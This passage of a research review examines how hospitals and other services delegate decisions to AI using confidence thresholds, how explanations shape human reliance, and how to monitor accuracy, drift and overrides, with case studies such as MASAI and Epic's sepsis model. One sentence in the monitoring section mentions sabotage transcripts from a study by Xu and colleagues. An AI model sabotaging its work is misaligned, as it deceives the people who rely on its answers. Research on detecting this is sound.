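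On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the phrases behind its answer were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. On the reviews, explanations written by a person did no better than those the software generated, so poor quality doesn't seem to be the main problem.

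The book reviews were an exception, because people who saw an explanation of a wrong answer did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. People working alone got most of the reviews right that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers noticed these obvious errors and became warier. If so, explanations do the least harm on tasks where people can catch the AI's mistakes without them.

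*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023) reports an experiment on whether explanations protect people from an AI with a systematic fault. The 457 clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, and some saw predictions from a faulty model, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray, which for the faulty models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

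The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The faulty models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Although the heatmaps showed that the faulty models were using the wrong part of the image, they prevented few of the clinicians' mistakes.

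Results from telehealth look much better at first. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 clinicians used a smartphone photo and a list of symptoms to judge whether patients had strep throat. They judged four cases with the Centor score, a standard checklist, and then four with a simulated AI. The AI's answer came with either its general accuracy figures, bars for four signs such as pus and redness, or photos of other patients.

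| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature bars | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Healthy cases identified (no strep) | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |

The AI was right about every patient, so a clinician who accepted every answer would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore could not test whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. It also had no group that saw the AI's answer alone, so it could not isolate what the additions contributed. The checklist was easy to beat because it put the chance of strep at 11–17% even for patients who had it, and anyone following it literally would have called every case negative.

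The comparison among the three additions is more informative, because Gomez and colleagues assigned them at random. Clinicians who saw similar cases agreed with the AI significantly more often than those who saw feature bars. More agreement is better if the AI is always right, but similar cases could be the more dangerous display if it makes mistakes.

### Newer evidence on right and wrong answers

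In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. For each question, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, first by itself and then with one of six kinds of support, including written and visual explanations. The AI was right 77.5% of the time.

Seeing the AI's answer alone raised the participants' accuracy from 71% to 80% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 42% to 26% when the AI was wrong. Overall, their accuracy rose by only 3 points, to 67.5%. They would have scored 10 points higher by accepting every answer the AI gave.

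The effect of the explanations is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, written explanations significantly improved accuracy, but according to its results section, visual explanations did and written ones had no significant effect. Only 18 people saw each kind of explanation, and they were seeing each question for the third time. Nobody saw the questions a third time without added support, so any improvement could be partly due to people reconsidering their answers.

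Haas and colleagues describe a radiology study with a clearer pattern. Radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answers, but they also overruled fewer of its mistakes. The formula shows how both can be true. If an AI is right on 90% of scans, accepting one more percentage point of its right answers offsets accepting 9 more points of its wrong ones. On deferred scans where the AI is right 61.0% of the time, it offsets only 1.6 points. Heatmaps could therefore raise accuracy on a hospital's ordinary scans and lower it on the ones the AI defers.

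### Explanations from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, even when no one asks. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, and noted which features made them believe it. They then tested those features on 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

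| Feature | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | Not compared | Fell |

Only sources clearly passed the acceptance test. They let people check an answer against something outside it, whereas an explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake. But links to sources can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rarely clicked on the links, and an evaluation that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in the answers of AI search engines. A hospital that adds sources should therefore check that they support the answers and that staff open them.

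Self-contradiction works as a warning because readers can see it. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. The evidence is weaker here, since only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves and those questions may have differed in other ways. A service also can't count on its AI to contradict itself when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could look for contradictions and highlight them.

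Explanations also made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Someone working on a deferred case could therefore stop looking too early.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On one type of question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Choosing at random between their two AIs' answers would have been right 59.4% of the time.

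Teams with a wrong first answer abandoned it 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, two AIs disagreed, and the players switched to the less confident AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation was based on the question's wording.

Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations, so they can't say that the citations caused the switching, because an AI may write better explanations for easier questions. When they used match recordings to classify why teams revised their answers, explanations accounted for 4.4% of decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AIs and 35.0% for the players' own knowledge.

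One study compared what makes an AI's explanation reliable with what makes people choose it. Coherent reasoning predicted with 72% accuracy whether the AI was right. Players' choices followed more superficial features, and the presence of quotation marks alone predicted them with 70% accuracy. Only one feature was among the six best predictors of both correctness and players' choices, namely how well the explanation was grounded in evidence from the question. An AI that quotes a lot without supporting its answer could therefore still persuade people.

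### Explaining only the low-confidence cases

Ibrahim suggests giving explanations only for cases on which the AI has low confidence. This would spare staff from reading reasons they don't need. In the worked example with 10,000 cases, the AI keeps 5,620, so at 20 seconds per explanation staff would save about 31 hours. They would save this time only in services where staff look at the cases the AI keeps.

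The proposal also puts explanations on deferred cases, but if their main effect is to make people accept more answers, they are safest on kept cases that staff can override. The AI is right on 86.0% of those kept cases, so acceptance of wrong answers would have to rise about six times as much as acceptance of right ones to lower accuracy, compared with 1.6 times on deferred cases. Most explanations also reveal the AI's answer. For example, bars that point towards pneumonia reveal it even if the word isn't on the screen. In the wildlife experiment, revealing a doubtful answer lowered accuracy.

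Bansal and colleagues tested a related idea they called adaptive explanations. When the AI's confidence was above the median (about 89% for both kinds of review), the screen highlighted only the phrases that supported its answer. Below the median, it also highlighted the phrases that supported the opposite answer. In these low-confidence cases, people agreed with the AI less often than when they saw only the phrases supporting its answer. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better than when they were shown only the AI's confidence.

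Part of the reason may be that the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews. Making people reject 10% more of its answers, right and wrong alike, would have lowered their accuracy on those reviews by 4.4 points. To benefit from this kind of doubt, people had to reject wrong answers more than two and a half times as readily as right ones. The AI was wrong on only one of the 25 high-confidence reviews, and a one-sided explanation did not help people find that error.

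Xu and colleagues came closest to testing Ibrahim's proposal when they gave people top-2 assistance on low-confidence questions. It helped significantly only where the AI was right. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, some relied on the suggestions instead of reading the material. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people one claim to look for in a long text.

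Xu and colleagues found no such imbalance when people answered smaller parts of a question, and they attribute this to people not seeing the AI's answers. But in their description of the method, participants saw the AI's proposed answer to every part, so the comparison can't establish that hiding the answers prevented the imbalance.

### Designs that keep the answer hidden

An interface can show why the AI deferred a case without revealing the AI's tentative answer. A radiologist might see a message that the scan is blurred, that it resembles few scans in the training data, or that the AI often makes mistakes on images from portable machines. Each message would direct her attention to a specific difficulty. The software would need some way to identify the difficulty besides the confidence score, such as a filter for novel cases. None of the experiments here tested such messages.

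Another option is to show evidence without a verdict, like the search results and quotations that helped new raters in the fact-checking experiment. In a hospital, the evidence could be past scans with known diagnoses, but the choice of scans can also reveal the AI's answer. Gomez and colleagues' screen showed two patients who resembled the current one and had the diagnosis the AI predicted, and two with the opposite diagnosis who were not chosen for resemblance. A clinician could infer the AI's answer by seeing which pair looked more like the current patient. The layout would not reveal the answer if the software used the same measure to pick the closest scans from each diagnosis and showed equal numbers of them in random order.

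Showing the case for both answers could also work for a yes-or-no question if the screen doesn't mark which one the AI prefers. Bansal and colleagues always marked it, so they didn't test this. The approach is riskier when there are many possible answers, because a list may lead people to overlook answers that aren't on it. That could explain why people who saw Shi and colleagues' three candidates caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

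Hiding the AI's verdict but showing its heatmap is less effective, because a bright spot on the left lung still suggests that something is there. Ma and colleagues did improve reliance with an interface that hid the AI's suggestion but kept its explanation. But they compared it with a display of the AI's confidence, so the result doesn't show that the explanation helped more than showing nothing would have.

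The safest time to show a full explanation is after the radiologist's decision is final, when she can learn from the explanation without it affecting that case. If she can still change her decision, the process becomes a two-step workflow, with the risk that Spillner and colleagues found.

### What clinicians say they want

Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses, who valued explanations most for complex or unfamiliar patients. One nurse said moving a patient to another bed needs less explanation than telling pneumonia from a similar lung disease. Another thought junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter for building trust at first and become less important as people get to know a tool.

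These preferences support Ibrahim's proposal, since complex and unfamiliar cases are often the ones an AI defers. But a junior nurse with an unfamiliar patient would also struggle to notice that a plausible explanation is wrong. We can't tell from the interviews how often that would happen, because nobody measured decisions.

The clinicians were also largely untroubled when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate, which it always was in the interview scenarios. On a ward, they would not know in advance whether an alert was accurate, and a reason that doesn't fit the patient might be their only warning of a false alarm. If they ignored such reasons, they would miss the kind of cue that made Kim and colleagues' participants more careful.

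Haas and colleagues asked 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff to compare three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred the SHAP chart because they could understand it quickly. They also liked counterfactuals, which show what change in a patient's values would alter the prediction, because these seemed to suggest an action. Counterfactuals could mislead, however, since changing a value in the model is not the same as treating the patient. The participants found the third kind, a short rule sufficient to produce the prediction, too superficial.

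More information doesn't necessarily increase trust either. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 US doctors either a shorter or a longer description of a hypothetical decision tool. The longer description did not significantly change their confidence in their decisions or how much they thought the tool improved care. However, both descriptions covered the tool as a whole and did not explain its output in a particular case.

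In studies that measured both, users' opinions of the AI often did not match their performance with it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 70% of workers found the AI useful on beer reviews when it gave adaptive explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly higher. In the strep throat study, clinicians trusted the AI with feature bars less than they trusted the checklist, but they agreed with the AI more. Of the three AI displays, the feature bars also received the highest average rating for understanding, though the differences could be due to chance. The bars are similar to the SHAP chart that the heart specialists preferred, but clinicians who saw them made the fewest correct diagnoses of the three groups.

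## Performance monitoring

Staff can prefer a display that makes them less accurate, so a service can't rely on their opinions to judge how well delegation works and has to check answers instead. Delegation makes this harder because people see only some of the cases.

### What to measure

Suppose a hospital runs the worked example on 10,000 cases a month. It needs six separate measurements.

| Measurement | Value in the worked example | What the hospital needs |
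|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy on kept cases | 86.0% | Correct diagnoses for kept cases, which nobody routinely reviews |
| AI accuracy on deferred cases | 61.0% | Correct diagnoses, and a record of the AI's answers even if the screen hides them |
| Human accuracy on deferred cases | 71.9% | Correct diagnoses and the staff's answers |
| Deferral rate | 43.8% | A count |
| Calibration | No gap between confidence and accuracy | Correct diagnoses at every level of confidence |
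| Right and wrong overrides | 170 right, 407 wrong | Correct diagnoses for kept cases that staff changed |

The override figures assume that staff decide a random 30% of kept cases themselves, as in the earlier calculation. Their answers differ from the AI's on 577 of those 1,686 cases.

Overall accuracy can stay level while one part of the system gets worse. If the AI's accuracy on kept cases falls by 5 points, the hospital gets 281 fewer correct answers a month. If practice makes staff 6.4 points more accurate on deferred cases over the same period, the hospital gains 281 correct answers and overall accuracy stays at 79.8%. But 281 more patients a month then have a wrong answer in their files that nobody has reviewed.

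Even accuracy on kept cases can hide the most harmful errors. Suppose 100 of 5,000 kept scans show pneumonia, and the AI's only errors are missed pneumonias. If the misses rise from 10 to 40, accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The hospital should therefore count missed pneumonias and false alarms separately.

Staff accuracy has to be measured on deferred cases, because deferral changes the mix of cases people see. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), learning-to-defer systems passed people a disproportionate share of the rarer class at every deferral rate. The paper also describes the prevalence effect, in which people searching images make more errors, mostly missed targets, when no more than 10% of the images contain a target. Changing the deferral threshold can therefore change staff accuracy even if their skill stays the same.

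Simple counts are also useful for monitoring. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that during a trial in Aberdeen, the mammograms of 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the AI because an old coding error ended sessions after 30 idle minutes. A daily count of cases received would have revealed this problem, which no measure of accuracy would have detected.

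### Cases that nobody checks

If people review only the cases the AI defers, the hospital never learns how often the AI is wrong on the cases it decides itself. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows how badly this can turn out on a social media platform. In the paper's model, the AI immediately decides whether each new post stays up and whether to queue it for human review. Reviewers correct the AI's mistakes, and the AI learns only from their verdicts, so an unreviewed post gives it no label to learn from.

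In Lykouris and Weng's example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the AI has no data on videos yet. Videos circulate for a much shorter time, so reviewing a text post prevents more harm. The review rule uses the most optimistic estimate of the harm each review could prevent, and reviewers take the next post from the longer queue. The text queue is already long when the first videos arrive, and it stays longer than the video queue. Lykouris and Weng prove that reviewers will almost certainly never see a video. The AI's estimate of the harm in videos therefore stays at its starting value of zero, and it leaves them all up.

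Each choice in this example makes sense for the post in question, but the rule fails because it ignores the value of a label for later posts. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue, for posts of any type that the AI can't yet confidently call harmful or harmless on average. Reviewers deal with this queue first, but it holds only one post at a time, so it takes up little of their capacity.

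A hospital couldn't rely on this method to detect drift, because the algorithm stops requesting labels for a type once it has determined that type's harmfulness. Stopping is safe only because the model assumes that the harmfulness of each type never changes. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a similar problem with language models, where a label also arrives only after the system has deferred a case and an expert has handled it.

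A service that uses a confidence threshold also does not find out how often the AI is confident and wrong. This would have been the case with Xu and colleagues' sabotage transcripts.

In some services, a decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of card fraud, where a bank can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approves it. An expert who reviews a declined purchase can offer an opinion but can't observe the outcome. To measure the AI's accuracy on purchases it would normally decline, the bank would have to let a small random share of them through and accept some losses. Without doing so, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, it can't assess human or machine accuracy on them.

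### Audit samples

X-rays don't have this problem, because a radiologist can still read a scan after the AI has reported it. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider a service in which the AI reports normal scans without a radiologist. This would rule out the usual audits of reporting discrepancies, so they suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the scans the AI calls normal. They doubt that incident reports would be enough, because people report so few problems with medical devices.

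To measure an accuracy of *p* to within *m* either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about this many checked cases:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

Estimating an accuracy near 86% with a margin of error of 2 points requires a sample size *n* of about 1,160 cases. This is a fifth of the kept cases in a month, and reading them would add about a quarter to the staff's workload. A margin of 5 points requires only 185 cases.

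Detecting a large fall in accuracy takes fewer cases than measuring accuracy precisely. If the hospital knows that the AI is usually 86% accurate, checking about 110 cases gives it an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 76%. Small changes in a very accurate AI take more cases to detect, about 670 for a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5%.

The checkers also need to be more accurate than the staff in the worked example. Someone who is right 71.9% of the time would agree with the AI on only 66% of kept cases, although the AI is right on 86% of them. If the AI became 10 percentage points less accurate, agreement would fall by only about 4 points. The hospital could use a panel of radiologists instead, or wait for the patients' outcomes.

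Waiting for later outcomes gives a fuller measure of an AI's accuracy, but it can take years. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on the scans of about 116,000 women from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The AI identified 91.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found, but 54.1% of all the cancers found either at that screening or over the next 39 months.

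The prevalence effect is also a risk in audits. A checker who reads only scans that the AI has called normal will see very little disease and may miss some of it. The hospital can reduce this risk by mixing the audit scans into ordinary work without marking them, which also hides the AI's answer from the checker.

Lykouris and Weng object that reserving staff for labelling can waste staff time, because the number of incoming cases varies. A hospital can choose a random sample of cases and have staff read them during quieter hours.

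### A worked example of drift

AI models often become less accurate after launch. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a study by Vela and colleagues that found a decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but cautions that this figure does not estimate what share of medical tools will get worse.

Suppose new X-ray machines make the AI in the worked example 10 points less accurate at every confidence level, but its confidence scores stay the same.

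| | Before drift | After drift, threshold 0.719 | After drift, threshold 0.819 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred cases, out of 10,000 | 4,380 | 4,380 | 6,380 |
| AI accuracy on kept cases | 86.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 75.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of the AI and staff together | 79.8% | 74.2% | 75.2% |

The deferral rate doesn't change as the AI gets worse, so a hospital that monitored only the AI's scores wouldn't notice the decline. Monitoring the gain over the AI alone would be even more misleading, because that gain rises from 4.8 to 9.2 points as the AI gets worse. Okunola notes more generally, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, that indirect monitoring can miss drift that matters to patients, while direct monitoring needs correct answers that may not be available.

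The hospital could detect the drift by checking the AI's answers. In this example, it could do so without an audit, because the AI's accuracy on deferred cases also falls, from 61.0% to 51.0%. It would need the audit sample if the AI had become worse only on high-confidence cases.

After the drift, the AI matches the staff's accuracy at a reported confidence of 0.819. Moving the threshold there recovers only 1 of the 5.6 lost points, because most of the loss is on cases the AI still handles. It also sends staff 2,000 more cases to gain 100 correct answers. If the extra work made staff even 1.6 points less accurate, the benefit would disappear.

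### When to reset, recalibrate, retrain or stop

Changing the threshold is the right fix when the AI still ranks cases well but the old threshold no longer suits them. Kelly and colleagues found this problem when they ran the mammography AI at two London screening services without letting it affect care. They had set the threshold using scans from 2016, and the trial took place in 2023. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, they changed the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.98, the same as on the older scans.

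The problem showed up in the recall rate long before it could have shown up in accuracy. Screening detected cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women in the trial, too few to judge accuracy week by week. But recall rates also varied widely between weeks, and Kelly and colleagues warn that this makes drift hard to detect in this kind of screening.

Recalibration changes the scores instead of the threshold. In the drift example, subtracting 0.1 from every score would have the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.719 to 0.819. Recalibration is more useful when staff see the scores, or when drift affects some groups of cases more than others. Separate thresholds for each group are another option. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each type of machine had its own threshold. Even then, radiologists would have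 had to discuss at least twice as many cases as under the existing system.

If the AI has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, neither repair will restore its accuracy. It may need retraining, but *High Time for Pathology AI* advises finding the cause first. If a software update has changed the image format, for example, undoing the update may be enough. The article also recommends setting warning and stop levels in advance and keeping a way to return to the previous version.

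The worked example suggests where those levels could be. If the AI's accuracy fell by 14 points, it would be no better than staff on the cases it keeps at the old threshold. If its accuracy fell by 28 points, it would be no better than them even at full confidence, so people should decide every case. A hospital should stop sooner if the errors are dangerous or if it can't tell how many there are. Whichever repair it chooses, it needs a new audit, because a changed threshold or a retrained model calls for a fresh assessment of the claimed performance (*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*).

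### A sepsis model that fell short of its developer's figures

Some systems perform worse than expected from the start. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for separating patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Across the nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, little better than chance, to 0.72.

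*From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that a sepsis prediction model at one academic centre missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one cause was the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model may partly have been detecting their suspicions.

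Wong and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the first at all four health systems they studied, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, or raise many more false alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

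These studies compare the model's results with its developer's figures, not with its own earlier results, so they don't show drift. The model only gives advice. If decisions were delegated to it, the patients it wrongly scored as safe would get no second look, and the hospital might never find out how many there were.

### Showing staff the results of their overrides

Ibrahim suggests showing users how often they followed or overrode the AI, and what happened each time. In the worked example, staff who override at random would learn that only 170 of their 577 changes, or 29%, were right. That could persuade them to override less.

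The figures for one person would be much less certain. A radiologist with the same ability who had made 20 changes could easily have been right on anywhere from 2 to 10. The display should therefore include the number of cases and appear only once there are enough for the figures to be informative. The hospital also has to find the correct diagnosis for each change, or the display will leave out cases with unknown outcomes.

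Results for overrides alone leave out the wrong answers that staff saw and accepted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, separates simple measures, such as how often people agree with an AI, from measures of whether they were right to agree. A useful display would show both the wrong AI answers that staff accepted and the right ones that they rejected. Without outcomes, an override rate is only a warning sign, because a rise could mean either that staff have lost trust in a reliable AI or that they have noticed that the AI is unreliable.

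The closest evidence comes from Li and Steyvers' dot experiment, in which people learned to discount an overconfident AI. A monthly summary of overrides would give staff much less feedback than those participants had, and give it later.

### Personal and adaptive thresholds

Ibrahim also proposes giving users different thresholds. People who trust the AI too much would get a higher one, so they would have to decide more cases themselves. Distrustful people would start with a lower one that rises as they come to trust the AI. The second idea is odd, because it gives the AI the most cases when the user trusts it least.

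In the worked example, trust is also the wrong basis for setting the threshold. Randomly copying or overriding the AI's answers reduces the gain but doesn't change the confidence at which the AI and the person are equally accurate, so the best threshold stays the same. Suppose a radiologist copies half of the AI's answers on deferred cases. If she keeps copying at that rate, raising her threshold from 0.719 to 0.80 lowers the gain from 2.4 to 2.1 points. To make up the loss, the change would have to reduce the share she copies from 50% to 42%.

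A threshold based on each person's measured accuracy makes more sense. If one radiologist is right on 80% of deferred cases and another on 65%, personal thresholds would raise the gain by 0.7 points for the first and 0.5 for the second. But the hospital has to estimate their accuracy, and with 50 checked cases for each radiologist, errors in the estimates would reduce the gain by about 0.4 points on average, which is most of the benefit. With 200 cases each, they would reduce it by about 0.1 points.

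*Adjust for Trust* (2025) comes close to testing Ibrahim's idea. Participants each solved 30 problems, giving their own answer before seeing an AI's recommendation. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version. The studies tested assistance that adapted to each user's trust, and measured how often people switched to wrong recommendations and failed to switch to right ones. But people made every decision themselves, so the studies can't show whether personal thresholds would improve delegation.

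An adaptive threshold would move automatically. A sound version would use confirmed diagnoses to compare the AI with staff on cases just below the threshold, then raise the threshold if staff did better and lower it if the AI did. In the worked example, the threshold would settle near 0.719.

Without confirmed diagnoses, the system can treat its own errors as correct answers and learn from them. If it counts every answer the AI keeps and nobody challenges as right, the AI appears almost perfect, the threshold falls and more errors go unnoticed. If it counts every staff answer as right, the AI can never appear more accurate than staff, and the threshold rises until people decide everything. Copying also inflates agreement between staff and the AI. Near the threshold, staff who judge for themselves agree with the AI on 60% of cases, but those who copy half its answers agree on 80%. If the system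 treated agreement as a sign of accuracy, it would delegate more to the AI when staff relied on it too much.

Ibrahim cites work by Le Denmat, Desender and Verguts (2025) as evidence that agents can learn good thresholds from feedback on each decision. But kept cases provide that feedback only if someone audits them. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm adapts while collecting the labels it needs, but they evaluated it with proofs and simulations, not with real reviewers.

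### How many hospitals monitor their AI

Many hospitals don't collect even basic figures on how their models perform. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey and found that about three-quarters of US hospitals used machine learning in their records systems. In 2024, 58.1% of those hospitals evaluated and monitored it after launch. The share that checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

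These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor AI, because they come from voluntary responses, usually by the hospital's own chief information officer. Huang and colleagues adjusted for which kinds of hospital replied, but a hospital that reports monitoring may only collect complaints. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes radiology AI monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

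Monitoring is also less common where money is short. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals in which well-resourced health systems evaluated their models more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas did. In Huang and colleagues' data, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Those hospitals would struggle to find a developer's figures to compare with their own.

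## Results from real services

Some services have published enough about their AI to compare them on all four conditions. Two of them screen women for breast cancer with mammograms, which two radiologists normally read. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, in which an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 12 German screening sites where an AI marked low-risk scans as normal and warned radiologists who had cleared a suspicious one. Outside medicine, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a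 child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff sometimes saw wrong risk scores.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI decided | Whether one or two radiologists read a scan | Nothing alone; it tagged scans and raised alerts | Nothing alone, but staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk calls |
| What staff saw | Risk score from the start; marks on suspicious areas after a first look | "Normal" tag from the start; alert only after clearing a suspicious scan | Score from 1 to 20, the call itself and the family's records |
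| Training on the AI | Not reported, apart from instructions | Onboarding that covered the tags and alerts | Not reported; staff had learned to decide without the tool |
| Monitoring | Recall rate throughout; cancers found after 80,000 women | Live checks of the AI's output by its maker; details not reported | Not reported; the fault came to light some time after launch |
| Explanations | Location and score of suspicious areas | Location of suspicious areas | None |
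| Outcome | 29% more cancers found with 44% fewer readings | 18% more cancers found, similar recall rate | Staff corrected for many scores that were too low |

A person made the final decision on every case, so none of these is full confidence-based delegation. They differ in how much the AI settled without review.

### MASAI: one reader or two

In MASAI's AI group, a commercial product called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Software assigned women to the groups at random. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report these results for the full trial:

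| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The score alone determined whether to skip the second reading, while the radiologist still made the diagnosis. About 48,900 women, or 92% of the AI group, had no second reading, and nobody reviewed the choice to skip it.

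Lång and colleagues' safety analysis of the first 80,000 women gives some idea of what fuller delegation would have meant. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in six of them. If the AI had cleared those scans alone, the service would have avoided about two-thirds of its remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found in that group. More than six of the women with low scores may have had cancer, because a radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully, and some cancers come to light only later.

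Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the score from the start. They expected a low score to make radiologists slower to recall a healthy woman and a high score to make them search harder. They wanted the AI to influence radiologists, whereas most of the interface experiments treated that influence as a danger. For scans with scores of 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were to turn these marks on only after reading the scan themselves. The trial therefore used a two-step workflow for the location of a suspected cancer but not for the AI's overall score.

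Radiologists often decided against recalling women with high scores. Their instructions were to recall women in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the safety analysis, they recalled 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. The analysis could not show whether they were right not to recall the other 301, because that takes years of follow-up.

The trial had several safeguards. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone. When the AI failed to produce a score, as it did for 368 women, two readers read the scan as usual. The clinic checked that its recall rate did not fall below its pre-trial level, since a fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had dropped to 3 per 1,000 women.

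The AI group's lead in cancers found grew from 20% in the safety analysis to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI, helped by feedback on the women they recalled. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among about the last 26,000 women, a lead of 57%. This increase may reflect rapid learning, but with so few cancers it could be due to chance. Late registration of earlier cancers could also have affected the count.

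### Cancers that appeared later

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate.

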